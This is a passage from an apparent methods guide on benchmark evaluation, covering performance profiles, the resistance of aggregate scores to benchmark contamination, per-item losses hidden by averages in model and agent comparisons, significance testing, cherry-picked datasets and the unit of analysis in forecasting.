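Each solver is fastest on two of the six problems, so all three curves start at 33%. Solver A is within 1.3 times the best time on 67% of the problems, compared with 50% for B and C. At a factor of 1.5, C leads with 83%, and at a factor of 2 it reaches 100%, compared with 83% for A and 67% for B. A user who can't predict which kind of problem will come up should probably choose C, although it is fastest no more often than the others.

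Profiles also account for failures. A solver that fails on a problem never counts as close to the best on it, so its curve levels off at the share of problems it can solve. To average running times, authors must either drop the problems on which some solver failed, which penalizes the most reliable solvers, or make up a time for each failure. In Dolan and Moré's comparison of four solvers on control and estimation problems, LOQO was fastest on about 61% of the problems. But LOQO and MINOS were each within four times the best time on only about 70%, and SNOPT eventually solved more than 90%.

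One problem can change a performance profile by at most 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of problems. Dolan and Moré present this as protection against unusual results. This protection is effective with a large test set, but with seven problems, one can still move a curve by 14 percentage points.

The weakness of performance profiles is that they divide each solver's time by the best time, which depends on which solvers took part. Gould and Scott (2016) urged caution in *A Note on Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*, using a real application and a small artificial example. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam (2018) reprint the artificial example, which has five problems, in *Nested Performance Profiles for Benchmarking Software*. The table gives each solver's time as a multiple of the best time, first among all three solvers and then without solver A.

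| Solvers compared | Solver | Problem 1 | Problem 2 | Problem 3 | Problem 4 | Problem 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| A, B and C | B | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| A, B and C | C | 1.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |
| B and C | B | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B and C | C | 1.0 | 1.7 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

With all three solvers in the comparison, A is within twice the best time on every problem, C on 60% of them and B on 40%, so C appears to be the second-best choice. But if we remove A, B is within twice the best time on every problem and C still on 60%. B is four times as fast as C on problems 4 and 5, but the first profile doesn't show this at a factor of 2 because both take more than twice as long as A. A profile with several curves is therefore good evidence about which solver leads at a given factor, but it doesn't reliably rank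 the others.

Gould and Scott suggested drawing a series of profiles, removing the best solver after each one. Hekmati and Mirhajianmoghadam average such a series into one profile, which puts B ahead of C here. The average still depends on which solvers took part, and it is harder to interpret, since a point on the curve no longer gives the share of problems solved within some factor of a particular time. A simpler remedy is to divide by a fixed baseline instead of the best method, as a plot of fast*ₚ* against *p* does.

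### How many datasets a developer must train on to reach the top

Developers sometimes include a benchmark's questions in a model's training data, by accident or on purpose. Gordienko and colleagues studied how well different aggregates resist this. They used published scores from two suites and treated each subject or task as a separate dataset. MMLU has exam questions in 57 subjects, and its scores covered 22 models tested by HELM. BIG-Bench Hard has 24 reasoning tasks, and its scores covered 4,507 models from Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard.

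For each model, they calculated the fewest datasets its developer would have to train on to put it in first place, assuming that training on a dataset raises the model's score there to 100%. Under the arithmetic mean, the best strategy is to start with the datasets where the model scores lowest. For example, suppose a model averages 60% on ten tasks and the leader averages 70%. The model needs more than 100 extra points in total to take the lead. If it scores 20% on two of the tasks, training on those two adds 160 points, which is enough.

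Under mean win rate, improving on the same two tasks can at most move the model from last place to first on each, however low its scores were, so the developer usually has to improve it on many more tasks. In general, finding the set of datasets a developer could target with the least effort under this rule is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. This offers little protection in practice, because standard software found the exact answer for every model in both suites.

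The table gives the number of datasets that the median model needs.

| Aggregate | MMLU (57 subjects) | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

Under pairwise majority, a model must at least match each rival on half or more of the datasets. Mean win rate is the hardest rule to exploit on both suites. The median is harder to exploit than the arithmetic mean on MMLU, but slightly easier on BIG-Bench Hard. The arithmetic mean is easier to exploit than the win rate partly because weak models have a lot of room to improve. When Gordienko and colleagues adjusted for the improvement available to each model, the gap between these two rules shrank, especially on BIG-Bench Hard.

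Strong models need far less help than the median model to reach first place by cheating. On BIG-Bench Hard, 44 of the 4,507 models could each reach first place under the arithmetic mean by training on five tasks or fewer. The number falls to 22 under mean win rate and 15 under pairwise majority, which makes pairwise majority the safest rule against these strong models. On MMLU, training on five subjects would be enough for three of the 22 models under the mean, including the current leader, but only for the current leader under mean win rate.

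Gordienko and colleagues acknowledge that leaked questions may raise a score only partly and may harm a model's performance on other tasks, so real developers would probably need to cheat on more datasets than the table suggests. The study also assumes that only one developer cheats and that the list of models stays fixed. The second assumption makes the win rate look harder to manipulate than it is, because a developer can improve a model's win rate by submitting weakened copies of the model, without changing its training data. This is easy on open leaderboards, where one account can submit many models. The 4,507 entries for BIG-Bench Hard came from only 718 accounts.

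## Showing the instances where the method loses

An average gain is the difference between two other averages, the mean gain and the mean loss. If *d*ⱼ is a method's change on instance *j* and there are *n* instances, then

$$\bar d = G - L, \qquad G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(d_j, 0), \qquad L = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max(-d_j, 0)$$

Both sums are divided by all *n* instances, so *G* − *L* is the average improvement. Suppose a method improves two of ten instances by 100% and makes the other eight 5% worse. The mean gain is 20% and the mean loss is 4%, so the average is +16%, although the method loses on eight of the ten instances.

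Gains and losses can also cancel completely. *Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) examines repairs for models that have memorized test questions. A good repair returns the model's success rate on each question to that of a clean model, which never saw the questions. Researchers usually compare the two models' averages and treat a gap of zero as complete success. But if a repair leaves the success rate 20 points too high on half of the questions and pushes it 20 points too low on the other half, the averages match even though the rate on every question is off by 20 points.

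The mean absolute change is *G* + *L*, which is 20 points in this case. Readers can work out *G* and *L* from this number and the average, *G* − *L*, so a table needs only one more column to show how much the gains and losses cancel.

### Five losses in the coding-agent table

In five of the 49 cells in the 1GC-7RC table, the agent's mean score is worse than the baseline.

| Agent | Task | Baseline | Agent's mean | Relative change | Shortfall in standard deviations between runs |
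|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | Segmentation ↑ | 0.660 | 0.6036 | −8.5% | 0.32 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | Segmentation ↑ | 0.660 | 0.6259 | −5.2% | 0.20 |
| Opus 4.6 | Forecasting ↓ | 0.384 | 0.3895 | −1.4% | 0.81 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | Forecasting ↓ | 0.384 | 0.3880 | −1.0% | 0.91 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Forecasting ↓ | 0.384 | 0.3848 | −0.2% | 0.07 |

The simplest way to report losses is to count them, but the count needs a rule for ties. Without one, Kimi K2.6's loss of 0.2% counts as much as Kimi K2.5's loss of 8.5%. *RSI-Atlas* (2026), which tests AI agents on research tasks with different metrics, counts a result as an improvement only if it beats the starting value by more than a threshold, which is 1% of the starting value unless the task sets its own. By this rule, 24 of 40 submissions improved. The other 16 could have stayed the same or got worse, so it is better to count wins, ties and losses separately.

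The table below applies a 1% threshold in both directions to 1GC-7RC. Unlike the win rate in the previous section, these counts compare each agent only with the baseline.

| Agent | Wins / ties / losses | Mean gain | Mean loss | Aggregate | Worst task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 7 / 0 / 0 | 30.2% | 0 | 30.2% | Forecasting, +2.1% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 6 / 1 / 0 | 29.3% | 0 | 29.3% | Forecasting, +0.8% |
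| GPT 5.5 | 6 / 1 / 0 | 28.7% | 0 | 28.7% | Forecasting, +0.96% |
| Opus 4.6 | 6 / 0 / 1 | 28.3% | 0.2% | 28.1% | Forecasting, −1.4% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 6 / 1 / 0 | 23.3% | 0.03% | 23.3% | Forecasting, −0.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 / 1 / 1 | 20.2% | 1.2% | 19.0% | Segmentation, −8.5% |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 5 / 0 / 2 | 19.7% | 0.9% | 18.8% | Segmentation, −5.2% |

The mean loss is also the amount by which the aggregate would rise if the user kept the original script wherever the agent did worse. For Kimi K2.5, this would raise the aggregate from 19.0% to 20.2%.

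None of the five losses is well established. Each is smaller than the standard deviation across the agent's own runs. The standard error, which is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of runs, is a better measure for a mean of five runs. Qwen's forecasting loss is 2.0 standard errors and Opus 4.6's is 1.8, but a conventional test at the 5% level requires about 2.8 with five runs. This calculation also treats the baseline as exact, although Kampa and colleagues ran it only once.

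A small negative mean can give little information about individual runs. Kimi K2.6 had a slightly worse average forecasting error than the baseline, but it also produced the best single forecasting run of any agent. In that run, it trained the simple linear model from the starting script with a different error measure.

The segmentation losses are larger but even less certain, because the scores vary so much. Kimi K2.5's five runs have a mean of 0.604 and a standard deviation of 0.177. Several patterns would produce those figures, including four runs at about 0.68 and one at about 0.29. In that case, the agent would have beaten the baseline slightly in four runs and failed badly in one. A plot of the individual runs would show users whether this happened.

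### Charts that keep the losses visible

A sorted bar chart has one bar per instance, ordered from the largest gain to the largest loss. The bars should show log ratios, which treat gains and losses symmetrically. The chart below does this for Kimi K2.5, with one block for each 0.03 of log ratio.

| Task | Loss | Gain | Log ratio |
|---|---:|:---|---:|
| Image classification | | ■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■■ | +0.56 |
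| Language modelling | | ■■■■■■■■■■ | +0.29 |
| Tabular prediction | | ■■■■■■ | +0.18 |
| Text classification | | ■■■■ | +0.12 |
| Graph learning | | ■■■ | +0.08 |
| Forecasting | | | 0.00 |
| Segmentation | ■■■ | | −0.09 |

This chart shows that image classification dominates the total and that the segmentation loss is about as large as the graph-learning gain. If the experiments are repeated, each bar should also have an error bar.

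A scatter plot suits benchmarks that use one metric throughout, such as accuracy in many school subjects. Each instance is a point, with the baseline's score on the horizontal axis and the new method's score on the vertical axis, so points below the diagonal are losses. Unlike the bar chart, the scatter plot shows whether the losses occur where the baseline was already strong. Something like this seems to happen in 1GC-7RC, although its metrics differ too much to share one plot. All the losses there are on forecasting, where the baseline nearly matches the published reference, and segmentation, where the starting script already uses a pretrained network.

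For hundreds of instances, the average of the worst tenth of the changes is a useful summary. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) calls this worst-tail degradation and rounds the tenth up to a whole number of items. With seven instances, the worst tenth is a single instance, so the measure adds nothing to the "worst task" column above.

Zhang and colleagues used it to test whether irrelevant text affects language models. They asked each question with and without about 21,000 characters of made-up words before it. They tested eight models on up to 500 questions from each of four benchmarks and collected 20 answers per question in each condition. The table shows four of the 32 results. MMLU-Pro has exam questions in many subjects, and GPQA has graduate-level science questions.

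| Model and benchmark | Average change | Mean absolute change per question | Average change in the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, MMLU-Pro | 0.0 points | 4.3 points | −19.7 points |
| GPT-5.5, MMLU-Pro | +0.3 | 2.4 | −10.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPQA | +8.5 | 13.6 | −21.5 |
| Mistral Large 3, GPQA | −3.0 | 11.3 | −53.2 |

GPT-4.1 appears unaffected on average, but its success rate fell by about 20 points on the worst tenth of the questions. Gemini gained 8.5 points from meaningless text, yet lost about as much as GPT-4.1 on its own worst tenth. The correlation between two models' changes on MMLU-Pro averaged 0.00, so knowing which questions one model loses doesn't help predict another's losses.

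The worst tenth of questions shows a loss even when nothing has changed, because it contains the questions with the worst luck. Suppose a model has a 50% chance of answering every question correctly in both conditions. With 20 answers per condition, the measured change on a question has a standard deviation of about 16 points, so the worst tenth would show a loss of about 28 points from chance alone. Real models answer many questions almost always correctly or almost always wrongly, which reduces the effect. Zhang and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by comparing random redraws of the answers given without added text, and subtracted it from the figures above.

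This correction affects a comparison that Reynolds (2026) calculated from the same data in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*. Across the 32 results, the median size of the average change was 0.68 points, while the median of the mean absolute change was 6.78 points. The second figure appears to include the noise. Zhang and colleagues' corrected values have a median of about 4.0 points, so the movement of individual questions was about six times the net change, not ten. The 32 results are also far from independent, because they share questions and related models.

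Reynolds also points out that a chart of changes can't show a failure that an update leaves unchanged. If a model gets the same ten questions wrong before and after an update, the change on each is zero and the worst tenth shows no loss. Papers that report changes should therefore report the scores too.

### Items that get worse under a better model

The same cancellation happens inside a single instance, where a small rise in accuracy can result from many questions getting better and almost as many getting worse. Three studies from 2026 measured this in model upgrades, rewritten prompts and instructions for agents.

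Xu and Wu (2026), in *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, compared OpenAI's GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They asked each model the same 900 questions 50 times. The questions came from SuperGPQA (graduate-level knowledge), the hard part of Omni-MATH (olympiad mathematics) and IFBench (following detailed instructions). They counted a question as reliably better or worse only if its success rate changed by at least 20 percentage points and the change passed a statistical test.

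| Upgrade | Benchmark | Change in average | Questions reliably better | Questions reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | SuperGPQA | +2.3 points | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +7.3 | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| | IFBench | +1.9 | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +1.4 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | −4.1 | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| | IFBench | −3.9 | 6.7% | 13.3% |
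| GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol | SuperGPQA | +3.8 | 10.8% | 4.8% |
| | Omni-MATH hard | +3.2 | 10.0% | 5.0% |
| | IFBench | −2.0 | 10.7% | 13.3% |

All nine comparisons showed reliable gains on some questions and reliable losses on others. In the six where the average rose, performance got reliably worse on 4.4% to 8.3% of the questions. The comparisons overlap, since the last three reuse the answers from the other six. Xu and Wu also screened eleven benchmarks and chose the one in each of three categories with the largest share of questions on which at least one model's success rate was between 10% and 90%. This makes sense for a study of change, but it means the percentages would probably be lower on many other benchmarks.

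*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (Mitra and Mahmud, 2026) studied automatic prompt optimization, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites the instructions given to another. GPT-5 rewrote the instructions for two smaller models. On 49 questions about whether a statement counts as hearsay in a US court, GPT-4.1 Mini went from 35 correct answers to 36. Seven answers became right and six became wrong, so the totals differed by only one even though 13 outcomes changed. GPT-4o-mini went from 35 to 34, with eight answers becoming right and nine becoming wrong.

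Losses can only occur among questions the baseline answered correctly, so it makes sense to report them as a share of those. GPT-4o-mini lost nine of its 35 correct answers, or 26%, which conveys the risk of switching prompts better than a two-point drop in accuracy. Losses don't always cancel gains, however. On a test of rewriting private requests, GPT-4.1 Mini gained ten items and lost none.

Tank and Nama (2026), in *The Regression Tax*, tested "skills", which are instruction files like those in *Prompt2Skill*. They gave three agents 486 office tasks each, first without skills and then with each of three skill libraries. Every library made agents fail some tasks that they had solved without it. Over all 18 comparisons, agents using a library solved 553 tasks that they had failed without it and failed 324 that they had solved, so the losses cancelled 59% of the gains.

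Counting only the gains can reverse a ranking. The table shows results for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 on 94 questions about US Treasury documents. Without skills, it answered 68 of them correctly.

| Skill library made with | Tasks gained | Tasks lost | Net effect | Share of solved tasks lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's tool | 12 | 7 | +5 | 10% |
| Tank and Nama's own tool | 11 | 4 | +7 | 6% |
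| Anthropic's tool | 10 | 2 | +8 | 3% |

The libraries' net effects differ by at most three tasks out of 94, and each agent tried each task only once per condition. These results are therefore a good example of why losses matter, but weak evidence about which library is best. On the spreadsheet tasks, the leading libraries often gained more tasks as well as losing fewer.

Tank and Nama read the records of all 81 losses on the Treasury questions to find the causes. In 59 cases, they concluded that a skill's procedure had led the agent to read the wrong input, such as the wrong table or year. In another 14, the agent never opened a skill, but they found evidence that the short descriptions in its prompt had changed its behaviour. A developer can therefore use a list of lost tasks to find out what to repair, which isn't possible with an average.

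Some losses come from the scoring. IFBench has a strict scoring rule and a loose one that allows small differences in format. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 3.9 points below GPT-5.5 under the strict rule and only 0.04 points below under the loose one. The loss matters to a company whose software reads the answers automatically, but a person reading them might not notice it. In Tank and Nama's spreadsheet tasks, the scoring program couldn't recalculate certain Excel formulas, so it marked correct answers as failures. Anyone who finds an unexpected loss should look at a few of the answers before blaming the method.

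### Telling a real loss from noise

A language model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on the next, so a real sign flip requires a lasting change in the success rate. A permutation test can check whether chance could plausibly explain the difference, by estimating how often a difference at least as large would appear if the labels "before" and "after" meant nothing.

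Suppose that a model answers a question correctly in all five runs before an upgrade and wrongly in all five runs after it. There are 252 ways to divide these ten results into two groups of five, and only two of them put all the right answers in one group. If the upgrade made no difference, such a clean split would therefore occur with a probability of 2/252, or 0.8%. In general, for *K* runs on each side, the probability of a complete reversal is

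$$p = \frac{2}{\binom{2K}{K}}$$

| Runs on each side | Ways to divide the results | Probability of a complete reversal by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 2 | 6 | 33% |
| 3 | 20 | 10% |
| 4 | 70 | 2.9% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.8% |

If the baseline and the method each run once on an item, and one is right and the other wrong, swapping their labels would give an equally extreme result. One run each therefore can't show that the method does worse on any particular item. Even if the baseline is right every time and the method is wrong every time, each needs four runs for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level, and smaller differences need many more.

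Testing hundreds of questions also produces false alarms, up to 25 on average for 500 unchanged questions at a 5% error rate. Xu and Wu used a standard correction that limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged questions to 5%. They then checked the whole procedure by shuffling the model labels on every question and repeating the classification 1,000 times. In at least 95% of the shuffles, the procedure flagged no questions, so noise is very unlikely to explain the losses in their table. This caution left between 8% and 25% of the questions in each comparison inconclusive, and some of those probably changed too.

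Xu and Wu also simulated a single run by drawing one answer per model at random for every question. Of the 202 reliable losses in the nine comparisons, 87 appeared as a change from right to wrong, 105 as no change and ten as an improvement. In these single answers, 175 questions appeared to get worse, but only 87 of them were reliable losses.

One run per item can still show roughly how many changes are real if the researchers also run the unchanged baseline twice. Mitra and Mahmud did this on 42 instruction-following items. Repeating an unchanged prompt altered one outcome, while a rewritten prompt altered ten, so the new prompt probably caused most of the ten. They didn't repeat this check on the hearsay questions, but the 13 and 17 changes there are hard to explain by noise of that size alone.

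Tank and Nama ran the baseline only once. Some of their 324 losses must be tasks that the agent would have failed on a second attempt without skills. One lucky success in that run can also count as a loss for all three libraries, because all three are compared with it.

Tank and Nama used McNemar's test, which counts only the tasks whose result changed. If a library had no effect, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. For ten gains and two losses, the probability of a split at least that uneven is 158/4,096, or 3.9%. The test measures only the net effect. Mitra and Mahmud's eight gains and nine losses are as even as 17 changes can be, so the test gives no evidence of a net effect, although all 17 changes could be real.

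For the same reason, the published data can't show whether the losses in 1GC-7RC are due to chance. Each agent has up to five runs per task and the baseline has one. Even if all five of an agent's runs were worse than the baseline, the baseline would be the best of six results, which happens by chance one time in six. Five runs of the baseline script on each task would allow a much stronger test and take little compute compared with the 245 agent runs.

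### Whether gains can pay for losses

A defender of the average could reply that it already includes the losses. If the same user receives all the gains and losses and can trade one for the other, only the total matters. Smith's laboratory, for example, runs the same jobs every night. If one job takes a minute longer and another takes an hour less, the laboratory is better off and doesn't need a chart of the slower job.

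This reply is correct only under fairly strict conditions. The first is that a loss matters as much as a gain of the same size. We can check how much this condition affects the ranking by counting each loss λ times, which turns the average into *G* − λ*L*. In the Treasury example, Anthropic's library scores 10 − 2λ and OpenAI's scores 12 − 7λ, so Anthropic's is better whenever λ is above 0.4. Most users would probably give losses more weight than that, so the plain average ranks these two libraries correctly for them.

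The average is less dependable for comparing Kimi K2.5 and Qwen 3.6+ in 1GC-7RC. Kimi leads by 0.2 points, but its mean loss is larger, and Qwen overtakes it when the loss weight λ is above about 1.6. People who replace a working system often give losses extra weight, because other things they have built depend on the old behaviour.

The second condition is that the gains and losses fall on the same person. Someone who uses Kimi K2.5 only for segmentation gets the 8.5% loss and none of the 75% gain on image classification. Different people may also care about different questions in a knowledge test. From GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, average accuracy on SuperGPQA rose by 2.3 points, but it rose by 19.1 points on the 16 history questions and fell by 27.5 on the four military science questions. Four questions are far too few to judge a subject, but they show how the same upgrade could help a historian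 and hurt a military officer.

When a user asks the same question many times, losses due to chance even out, but reliable losses persist. Reliable losses therefore matter a great deal to a company that sends the same few prompts to a model thousands of times, and much less to a person who asks something different each time.

The right summary also depends on whether the user can detect a loss before it does harm. A researcher who gives a coding agent a working script can score both versions on held-out data and keep the better one, so the mean gain *G* is closer than the aggregate to what that researcher gets. A user who has to accept whatever the method produces gets *G* − *L*.

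Some losses are unacceptable regardless of gains elsewhere. Reynolds gives an invented example of a law firm that uses an AI system to draft research memos, which lawyers then review. The firm tolerates serious defects in at most 3% of the reviewed memos, and it accepts no citation that leads nowhere, however good the other memos are. On questions about termination clauses, one of 200 reviewed memos has a serious defect. On questions about notice periods, 18 of 200 do, and two contain citations that lead nowhere.

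If the firm looked only at the combined defect rate of 4.75%, it would reject the system for both kinds of question. Judged separately, the system is acceptable for termination clauses but not for notice periods.

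## Choosing the instances and their weights

A method that wins on some instances and loses on others looks better or worse depending on which instances are in the table. We can test how much a result depends on any one instance by leaving each out in turn and recalculating the aggregate. The table below shows the results of this test for the top four agents in 1GC-7RC, using the published formula.

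| Task left out | Opus 4.7 | Sonnet 4.6 | GPT 5.5 | Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 29.3% | 28.7% | 28.1% |
| Language modelling | 28.6% | 28.3% | 27.0% | 26.6% |
| Image classification | 18.3% | 17.7% | 17.9% | 17.2% |
| Segmentation | 31.5% | 29.8% | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Graph learning | 33.6% | 32.7% | 31.8% | 31.1% |
| Tabular prediction | 31.8% | 30.9% | 30.0% | 29.4% |
| Forecasting | 34.9% | 34.0% | 33.3% | 33.0% |
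| Text classification | 32.5% | 31.4% | 30.6% | 30.0% |
| Both vision tasks | 17.6% | 16.0% | 17.7% | 16.3% |

Opus 4.7 stays first whichever single task we leave out. Sonnet 4.6 is second on the full set, but GPT 5.5 passes it if we leave out either image classification or segmentation. If we leave out both of these vision tasks, GPT 5.5 comes first and Sonnet fourth. Sonnet's second place therefore depends on the two vision tasks, although these leads are again small compared with the variation between runs.

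Dehghani and colleagues call this kind of dependence the "benchmark lottery". A method may look better partly because its field happened to adopt tasks that suit it. When they re-ranked models on the 70 possible sets of four SuperGLUE tasks, they got six different winners and nearly 60 different top-three lists. On Long Range Arena, a benchmark for models that process long inputs, the overall leader didn't come first on any of the five tasks they examined separately. A different model takes the lead in two of the four leave-one-out rankings they print.

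### Choosing datasets after seeing the results

Papers that introduce forecasting models usually test them on three to six datasets. In *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024) measured how much an author can improve a model's ranking by choosing the datasets. They tested 13 models, from simple statistical rules to large neural networks, on 13 common datasets (their table lists 14). They ranked the models by a percentage error, then looked for the subsets of datasets on which each model ranked highest.

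When four datasets were chosen to favor a given model, six of the 13 models (46%) could rank first and 77% could rank in the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. With six, 77% could still rank in the top three. Two neural networks, Informer and TCN, ranked anywhere from first to last on individual datasets, yet each could rank first on some set of five.

These percentages measure what an author could achieve by choosing datasets deliberately, and a random choice of four would put a weak model first much less often. But an author who develops a model on a few datasets and then publishes the results on those datasets benefits from a similar selection without noticing. Roque and colleagues estimate that using six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of naming the wrong winner by about 40%.

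Dau, Bagnall and colleagues (2018), who maintain a collection of datasets for classifying time series, show in *The UCR Time Series Archive* how convincing a selected table can look. Their example is an extract from an imaginary paper about a new method called FQT. The baseline gives each new series, such as a heartbeat recording, the label of the most similar series in the training data. FQT does the same with a different measure of similarity. Its error rate is lower than the baseline's on all 20 datasets in the table, by an average of 2.7 points. If the two methods were equally good, 20 wins out of 20 would happen about once in a million tries.

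FQT stands for "first quarter truncation". It throws away the first 25% of every series and then applies the baseline method unchanged. The results in the imaginary paper are real, but the archive had 85 datasets at the time. FQT reduces the error by at least one point on only 19 of them, and it raises the error by 23 points on one.

Readers usually can't tell whether authors picked their datasets before or after seeing the results. Dau and colleagues therefore ask authors to test on every dataset or explain why they didn't. They accept reasons that have nothing to do with the results, such as testing a slow method only on small datasets, or a method for heart recordings only on heart recordings. They don't accept lack of space as a reason, because a scatter plot can show any number of datasets.

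They also object to calling a method valuable because it works well on some problems, since that is useful only if we can tell in advance which problems those are. To test this, they predict the gain on each dataset from its training data alone, then plot the prediction against the actual gain on the test data.

### Why a significance test doesn't catch it

Komiyama and Maehara (2018), in *A Simple Way to Deal with Cherry-picking*, analyse an author who tries a method on many datasets and reports only the best results. Suppose that the method is no better than the old one, so that its gain on each dataset is random noise with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the author tries *N* datasets and reports one, the probability of finding at least one "significant" gain at the 5% level is

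$$1 - (1 - 0.05)^N$$

which is 64% for 20 datasets.

Requiring papers to report many datasets can make the selection problem worse. With *n* reported datasets, the average gain is significant if it exceeds 1.645/√*n*. This threshold falls as *n* grows, but the benefit of selection doesn't shrink in the same way. An author who tries 40 datasets and reports the best 20 will have an average gain of about 0.8, while the threshold is only 0.37. Komiyama and Maehara prove that, with enough datasets, an author can make a false claim of this kind while reporting up to about half of them. The same arithmetic suggests that much less selection can be enough, since dropping only the ten worst of 40 gives an average gain of about 0.42 against a threshold of 0.30.

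A stricter test could account for the selection, but it would require knowing how many datasets the author tried, and it would miss many real but modest gains. Komiyama and Maehara propose an inspector who runs both methods on fresh datasets and compares the average gain with the published one. In the example with 20 reported datasets, an inspector who tried 20 new ones would find an average gain near 0. The published gain of 0.8 would be 2.5 standard errors away, which is strong evidence of selection. They also tested the approach on 66 real datasets, on most of which gradient-boosted trees beat the simpler logistic regression. Selecting datasets made logistic regression look better, and the inspector could detect the bias.

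### 288 rankings from one benchmark

The list of datasets is only one of the choices an author can adjust. In *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021) reanalysed a comparison of 13 methods for predicting how long cancer patients survive, based on 18 datasets of clinical and molecular data. They varied four choices and left the methods' underlying results unchanged.

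| Choice | Options | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All 18, or roughly half of them: those with few or many patients, recorded events, clinical variables or total variables | 9 |
| Metric | Accuracy of the predicted survival probabilities, or of the ordering of patients by risk | 2 |
| Failed runs | Average the successful runs, use the score of random guessing, switch between these at a 20% failure rate, or lower the score in proportion to the failures | 4 |
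| Aggregate | Mean, median, average rank or number of first places | 4 |

These options give 9 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 288 rankings. Eight of the 13 methods come first in at least one ranking, and another four reach second place at best. The remaining method, Kaplan–Meier, reaches third place even though it ignores all information about individual patients. Ten of the 13 methods finish last, or tie for last, in at least one ranking.

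Few authors would try all 288 combinations of choices, so Nießl and colleagues also simulated someone who adjusts one choice at a time and keeps whatever helps a favourite method. Eight of the 13 methods reached their best possible rank this way, and 11 needed at most two adjustments.

A model that used only the clinical variables came first or second in about half of the rankings, which is better evidence in its favour than any single ranking. The metric and the datasets affected the order most, and the treatment of failed runs affected it least.

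All of these options are defensible, so authors should choose among them before they see any results. A rule for selecting datasets is better than a handpicked list because other people can apply it. The original cancer study took every dataset in one public archive that had five kinds of molecular data, more than 100 patients and recorded events for at least 5% of them. Before the first run, authors should write down their rule, what counts as one instance, the weight of each instance, and how they will treat failed and timed-out runs. A dated public copy lets readers check that the choices came first. Authors can change the plan later if they explain why and also show the results of the original plan.

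### What counts as one instance

The choice of instance is less obvious than the choice of dataset. A company that forecasts its sales can score its forecasts of total sales or its forecasts for each customer. Statisticians call the chosen instance the unit of analysis. Islam and Mohammed (2026) show in *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* that changing the unit can turn one of the best methods into one of the worst.

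They work for Field Nation, a marketplace where businesses hire technicians for on-site jobs. They kept the data, the period and the six-month forecasting horizon fixed. The data are the monthly values of completed work over 67 months. The baseline is the simple method the company uses, which takes the figure from the same month of the previous year and adjusts it for recent growth.

| | Market total | Individual customers |
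|---|---|---|
| Series scored | 1 | 1,887 |
| Baseline's rank | 2nd of 19 | 23rd of 25 |
| Methods significantly better than the baseline | 0 | 19 |
| Methods significantly worse | 10 | 4 |

A simple method forecasts the total well because the ups and downs of individual customers cancel out. In a typical month the total changes by 7% of its average level, while the median customer changes by 32%. Almost any method can forecast such a smooth total, so forecasting the erratic customers is a better test of which methods are good.

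The two columns also differ in other ways, because Islam and Mohammed used the company's normal evaluation at each level. They therefore tested several other explanations for the reversal.

| Possible explanation | Check | Baseline's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Different rivals and forecast dates | Use the same 19 methods and eight dates at both levels | 2nd on the total, 17th per customer |
| Different error measures | Score the total with the measure used for customers | 1st on the total |
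| Large customers dominate the total | Weight customers by the value of their work | 20th of 25 per customer |
| A few unusual customers | Redraw the customers at random 2,000 times | 23rd in 1,992 of the redraws |
| A short horizon | Forecast 12 months ahead, without one very slow method | 23rd of 24 per customer |

The most convincing check covers the levels between the two extremes. Islam and Mohammed split all 5,779 customers, including those with too little history to forecast individually, into more and more groups and scored the forecasts of each group's total. The table gives the baseline's rank among the same 19 methods.

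| Number of groups | Customers per group | Groups formed by size | Groups formed at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,779 | 2nd | 2nd |
| 5 | 1,156 | 14th | 6th |
| 25 | 231 | 14th | 10th |
| 125 | 46 | 16th | 15th |
| 625 | 9 | 16th | 16th |

The company's data are private, so it matters that the result also appears in public data. M5 contains sales records from ten Walmart stores, with about 30,000 combinations of product and store. Islam and Mohammed compared a baseline of the same kind with six simple methods. The baseline ranked first on the overall total and on the store totals, but last on the individual product–store series, where all six other methods were significantly better. When the comparison also included five large pretrained forecasting models, the baseline ranked second of 12 on the total and last on the individual series.

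The individual series in their third dataset, on Australian tourism, are already smooth, so cancellation should matter less. The baseline again fell from first to last of seven, but only one of its six rivals was significantly better, as the explanation predicts.

Both rankings are useful. Someone who plans the company's total revenue can keep the simple baseline, but someone who manages individual accounts should replace it. A table that doesn't state its unit of analysis could mislead either of them.

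### Equal weights and weights by size

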